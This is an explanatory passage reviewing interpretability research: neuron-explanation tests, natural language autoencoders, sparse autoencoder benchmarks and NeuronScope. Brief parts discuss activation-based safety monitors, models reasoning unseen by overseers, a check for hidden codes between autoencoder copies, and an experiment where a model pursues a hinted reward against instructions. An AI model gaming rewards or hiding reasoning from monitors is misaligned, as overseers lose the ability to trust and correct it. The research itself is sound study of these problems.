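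- **TokenChange** measures the effect directly. The researchers run 32 random passages through the model, run them again with the neuron held at a fixed value, and record which tokens' scores change the most on average.

They also used descriptions from the research organization Transluce, which wrote several descriptions from texts that activated the neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. They call this method MaxAct++. Other descriptions either combined the evidence from all three methods or consisted of the three finished descriptions joined together.

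Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, another language model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the average activation is higher for the first five, which would happen about half the time by chance. This test is much easier to pass than Huang and colleagues' F1 test, because the neuron does not have to fire on every sentence.

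In the output test, the researchers hold the neuron at fixed values while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". Three prompts and four values give twelve texts. The researchers then do the same with two other randomly chosen neurons, which gives two more sets of twelve. GPT-4o mini picks the set that best matches the neuron's description, so a random guess would be right one time in three. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose descriptions passed.

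| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 50 | 33.3 |
| MaxAct | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| MaxAct++ | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| All three, evidence combined | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Descriptions of what activates a neuron predicted its activations well but barely helped the judge recognize its effects. The pass rate was 36.9%, which means the judge recognized the effects only about 5% of the time, assuming it guessed at random otherwise. Selecting descriptions by their simulation scores raised the pass rate slightly, to 39%.

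Gur-Arieh and colleagues see this as the same gap that Huang and colleagues found, and it suggests that the problem is not limited to GPT-2 XL or to GPT-4's explanations. But it is not a replication, because the tests measure different things. If OpenAI's neuron that activates on periods made capital letters more likely, it would mediate between periods and capitals, and an interchange intervention could show this. The description "periods" might still fail the output test, because the judge would see texts with strange capitalization and no extra periods.

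A neuron or feature can need two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of how it affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example that activates on text about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. They also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, either the two complemented each other or the VocabProj description was more general.

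The output-based descriptions only partly fix the problem. VocabProj raised the pass rate on the output test by about nine points, to 45.8%, but the judge still chose the wrong set for more than half of the neurons. By the same rough calculation as before, the judge recognized the right effects about 19% of the time. VocabProj also lowered the pass rate on the input test by more than 14 points. Joining all three descriptions avoided most of this loss and kept nearly all of the gain, so it seems the best choice for someone who cares about both tests.

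Some of the remaining failures may have little to do with the descriptions. Scores on the output test were much higher, at around 66%, for features from the running list of numbers that passes between layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each feed-forward layer changes this list only gradually, which makes its neurons harder to steer. If holding one neuron at a high value barely affects the text, even a perfect description will not help the judge. This fits with the results of Huang and colleagues, who found no single neuron that changed the model's behavior as predicted.

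VocabProj works less well in early layers, and it can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so it cannot describe a neuron that responds to a token's position in the text. The researchers acknowledge that their output test is fairly noisy. They did not use interchange interventions, so we do not know whether ranking neurons by output-based descriptions would beat a random selection on tasks like the twelve from 2023.

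## Are short phrases and single neurons the right way to explain a model?

At the end of their paper, Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary English is precise enough to explain a model, or that the single neuron is the right thing to explain. They are more optimistic about explanations in a structured form, such as a programming language, that cover groups of neurons acting together.

### Vague phrases

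It is unclear whether one of OpenAI's explanations, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", covers question marks and exclamation marks. Suppose the neuron fires on periods but not on the other two. The explanation's precision is 1 if it covers only periods, but 0.33 if it covers all three marks. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is also unclear about whether the neuron should fire on 1995.

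More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the vague phrase "related to". Similarly, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could include other Italian dishes, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Even the researchers' own example, "years between 2000 and 2003", is unclear about whether 2000 and 2003 count, so they had to add a footnote saying that both years do.

Huang and colleagues point out that vagueness is part of what makes language useful. A small vocabulary can describe many things because people work out the exact meaning from context, and they can ask each other when the stakes are high. OpenAI's method offered no way to ask what an explanation meant. GPT-4 could have answered a follow-up question, but it was given only five texts for each neuron, so its answer might be another guess.

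The researchers removed sentences that were too ambiguous to judge, so vagueness does not explain the low F1 scores. Vagueness is a separate problem for anyone who uses the explanations and can't exclude unclear cases.

### Would a formal language be better?

One solution is to have the explainer write in a stricter form of English, in which "related to" always means the same thing. But readers would have to learn its rules, and the explanations would lose their main advantage. Huang and colleagues argue that if readers need training anyway, it may be better to use an existing language with exact meanings, such as a programming language.

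Writing explanations as programs would work well for some neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues used a simple program to check explanations about spelling. But no short program can pick out "words expressing appreciation". A program would need a long list of words or a language model to judge them, and the language model would bring the vagueness back. A formal explanation can also be precise but wrong. "Days of the week" is a clear label, yet the neuron it described fired on "Google" after the word "on".

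Explanations in ordinary words are useful because anyone can read them and use them to decide what to test next. Huang and colleagues say that OpenAI's explanations can help people explore hypotheses about a model, as long as anyone who bases decisions on them knows the error rates.

### Translating a model's activity into text

Anthropic has since put more weight on explaining models in words. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.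 Part of the motivation is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method called a natural language autoencoder. It describes everything a layer passes on at a single token, usually in a few short paragraphs, whereas OpenAI's method describes what one neuron responds to across many texts. The autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model. The first turns the layer's numbers into text, and the second tries to recover the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for text that helps the second.

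The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 if the second copy recovers the numbers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. But the text doesn't have to be true to score well, so they also tested its faithfulness in other ways.

Some tests use cases where the researchers know what information the numbers should contain. Performance on these improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. To check whether the two copies had developed a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations and translated them into French. The second copy could still recover the numbers almost as well. The explanations mostly agreed with sparse autoencoder features, but they were often more specific, which made them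 hard to compare.

The explanations did worse when checked against the text the model was reading. Many of their claims were false, and training did not reduce the rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were accurate, compared with 28% about people or other entities and 24% about details. False claims were usually still on the right subject, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the explanations for their themes and confirming any important finding with another method.

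They also ran causal tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, and the explanation suggested it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

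This test has a weakness, because adding the word "mouse" to the explanation might simply make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of direction had less effect. Like an interchange intervention, this experiment tests whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation implies.

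An outside test, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, shows that a high recovery score is weak evidence that a description is true. Before the main training, the two copies learn from descriptions written by another Claude model. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the normal way and another on descriptions that Claude had made false on purpose. The normal autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, and the one trained on false descriptions explained 68%. Yet 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims about the text were accurate, compared with only 0.7% of the other's. The main training had also lowered the normal autoencoder's accuracy, which was 21% beforehand.

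One likely reason is that the explanations usually quote the latest token correctly, even when the rest is invented, and this token may carry much of the information needed to recover the numbers. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and a fifth of the training documents Anthropic used for that model. The experiment's accuracy rates are far below those for Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. But as with the GPT-4 score, an explanation can do well on the measure used to produce it and still be mostly wrong.

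### Why concepts and neurons don't match up

Second, the paper argues that a model may spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in. The table gives an invented example of two numbers representing three concepts.

| Concept in the text | First number | Second number |
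|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 | 0 |
| Food | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cities | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first number changes for all three concepts and the second changes for both food and cities, so neither number belongs to a single concept. A later layer can still detect food by multiplying the first number by −0.5, multiplying the second by 0.87 and adding the results. This gives about 1 for food and −0.5 for dates or cities. The pair (−0.5, 0.87) is the direction for food. The arrangement works because most texts involve only a few of the concepts a model represents. If a text involved all three concepts, their contributions to each number would cancel out and the information would be lost.

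If models work like this, a single neuron will be hard to describe, and changing it alone will rarely have a clean effect. This fits the intervention test, which found no single-neuron effects. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend studying groups of neurons and other parts of the model, such as its attention heads.

In 2024, Huang, Wu, Potts, Geiger and Mor Geva followed up with RAVEL, a benchmark for methods that look for such directions. It tests whether a method can change one attribute that a model associates with something without changing the others. For example, the method might need to change the country the model associates with Paris but not the language. The best-performing method learned directions spread across many of the model's internal values and was trained using interchange interventions.

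### Sparse autoencoder features

Unlike RAVEL's best method, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need researchers to decide in advance which concepts to look for. It is a separate network that converts a layer's numbers into a much longer list of features, most of them zero on any given token, and then rebuilds the original numbers from the nonzero ones. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt numbers and the use of too many features. A language model usually labels the features afterwards, based on texts that activate them, so the labels can have the same faults as OpenAI's neuron explanations.

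*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these features against simpler methods. It shares four of the 2023 paper's five authors and again tests both detection and causal effect. It covers two layers in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features.

For the detection test, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contain each concept, and the methods had to distinguish these from texts that do not. Some of the negative examples were made difficult on purpose by using a related word in a different sense. The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.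 An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the instruction.

Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either test. Asking the model to include the concept steered it best, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. One of the simplest methods was among the best at detection and also beat sparse autoencoders at steering. It subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction.

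The comparison favors the simpler method in one respect, because it learned from up to 144 labeled examples per concept, while the sparse autoencoders had none. The benchmark also tests each feature together with its label. If a feature cleanly represents baseball but is labeled "competition", it will do badly on both tests.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took up this possibility in *Steering LLMs?*. They labeled features with the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, using a version of the F1 score adjusted for how common the tag is. They then removed rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas by their account Wu and colleagues used one strength for all.

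With these changes, features from several of the sites steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. They still did worse than prompting, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines does not extend to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen did not repeat the detection test.

The two studies are compatible. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their existing labels, the results were largely consistent with the poor results from 2025. AxBench measures how well a typical feature works with an automatically written label, while the reply measures how well carefully chosen features work with labels based on human tags. The tags may also have named easier concepts, since prompting improved with them too. For explaining a whole model, the typical feature matters more.

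The reply also fits the 2023 finding that activations on relevant words were a better guide to causal effects than GPT-4's explanations. Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen for their activity on tagged posts had the expected effects. Removing the filter for likely effects on the output made only a modest difference. A unit's activations can therefore be a useful guide to its effects if researchers measure them on labeled examples rather than relying on a phrase written from a few strongly activating examples.

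*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to total activity were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated each other. In the median autoencoder, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, made up 7.8% of the activity on a given input. An average that counts every feature equally can therefore hide problems with the few that contribute most.

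Heap and colleagues (2026) found that automated interpretability scores do not distinguish sparse autoencoders for trained models from those for models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a high score cannot show on its own that a feature reflects something the model learned. The feature may be easy to describe just because it follows patterns in the input text.

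### Keeping the neuron

*NeuronScope* keeps the neuron as the unit of explanation but gives each neuron several descriptions. A language model first writes one broad explanation that includes every pattern it finds in the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. The method then splits this explanation into single conditions, groups the similar ones and refines a description for each group. It found about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only a little over two in the Gemma and Qwen models it tested.

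Several descriptions should capture more of what a polysemantic neuron does than a single phrase would. But the method starts from texts that strongly activate the neuron, so it may still miss what activates it weakly. Its scores also don't show whether the neuron plays a causal role in the model's behavior.

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron project and co-wrote its 2023 report, now disputes that neurons are a poor unit for explaining a model. His informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference.

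On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things first responded to one concept and then came to respond to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A short phrase based on the strongest examples could easily leave out that connection and make the neuron look polysemantic.

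The estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a single job. They also concern whether people can understand a neuron, not whether it has an effect alone. A model could spread the concept of a year over hundreds of neurons that are each easy to describe, and swapping any one of them would still leave the model's answer unchanged.
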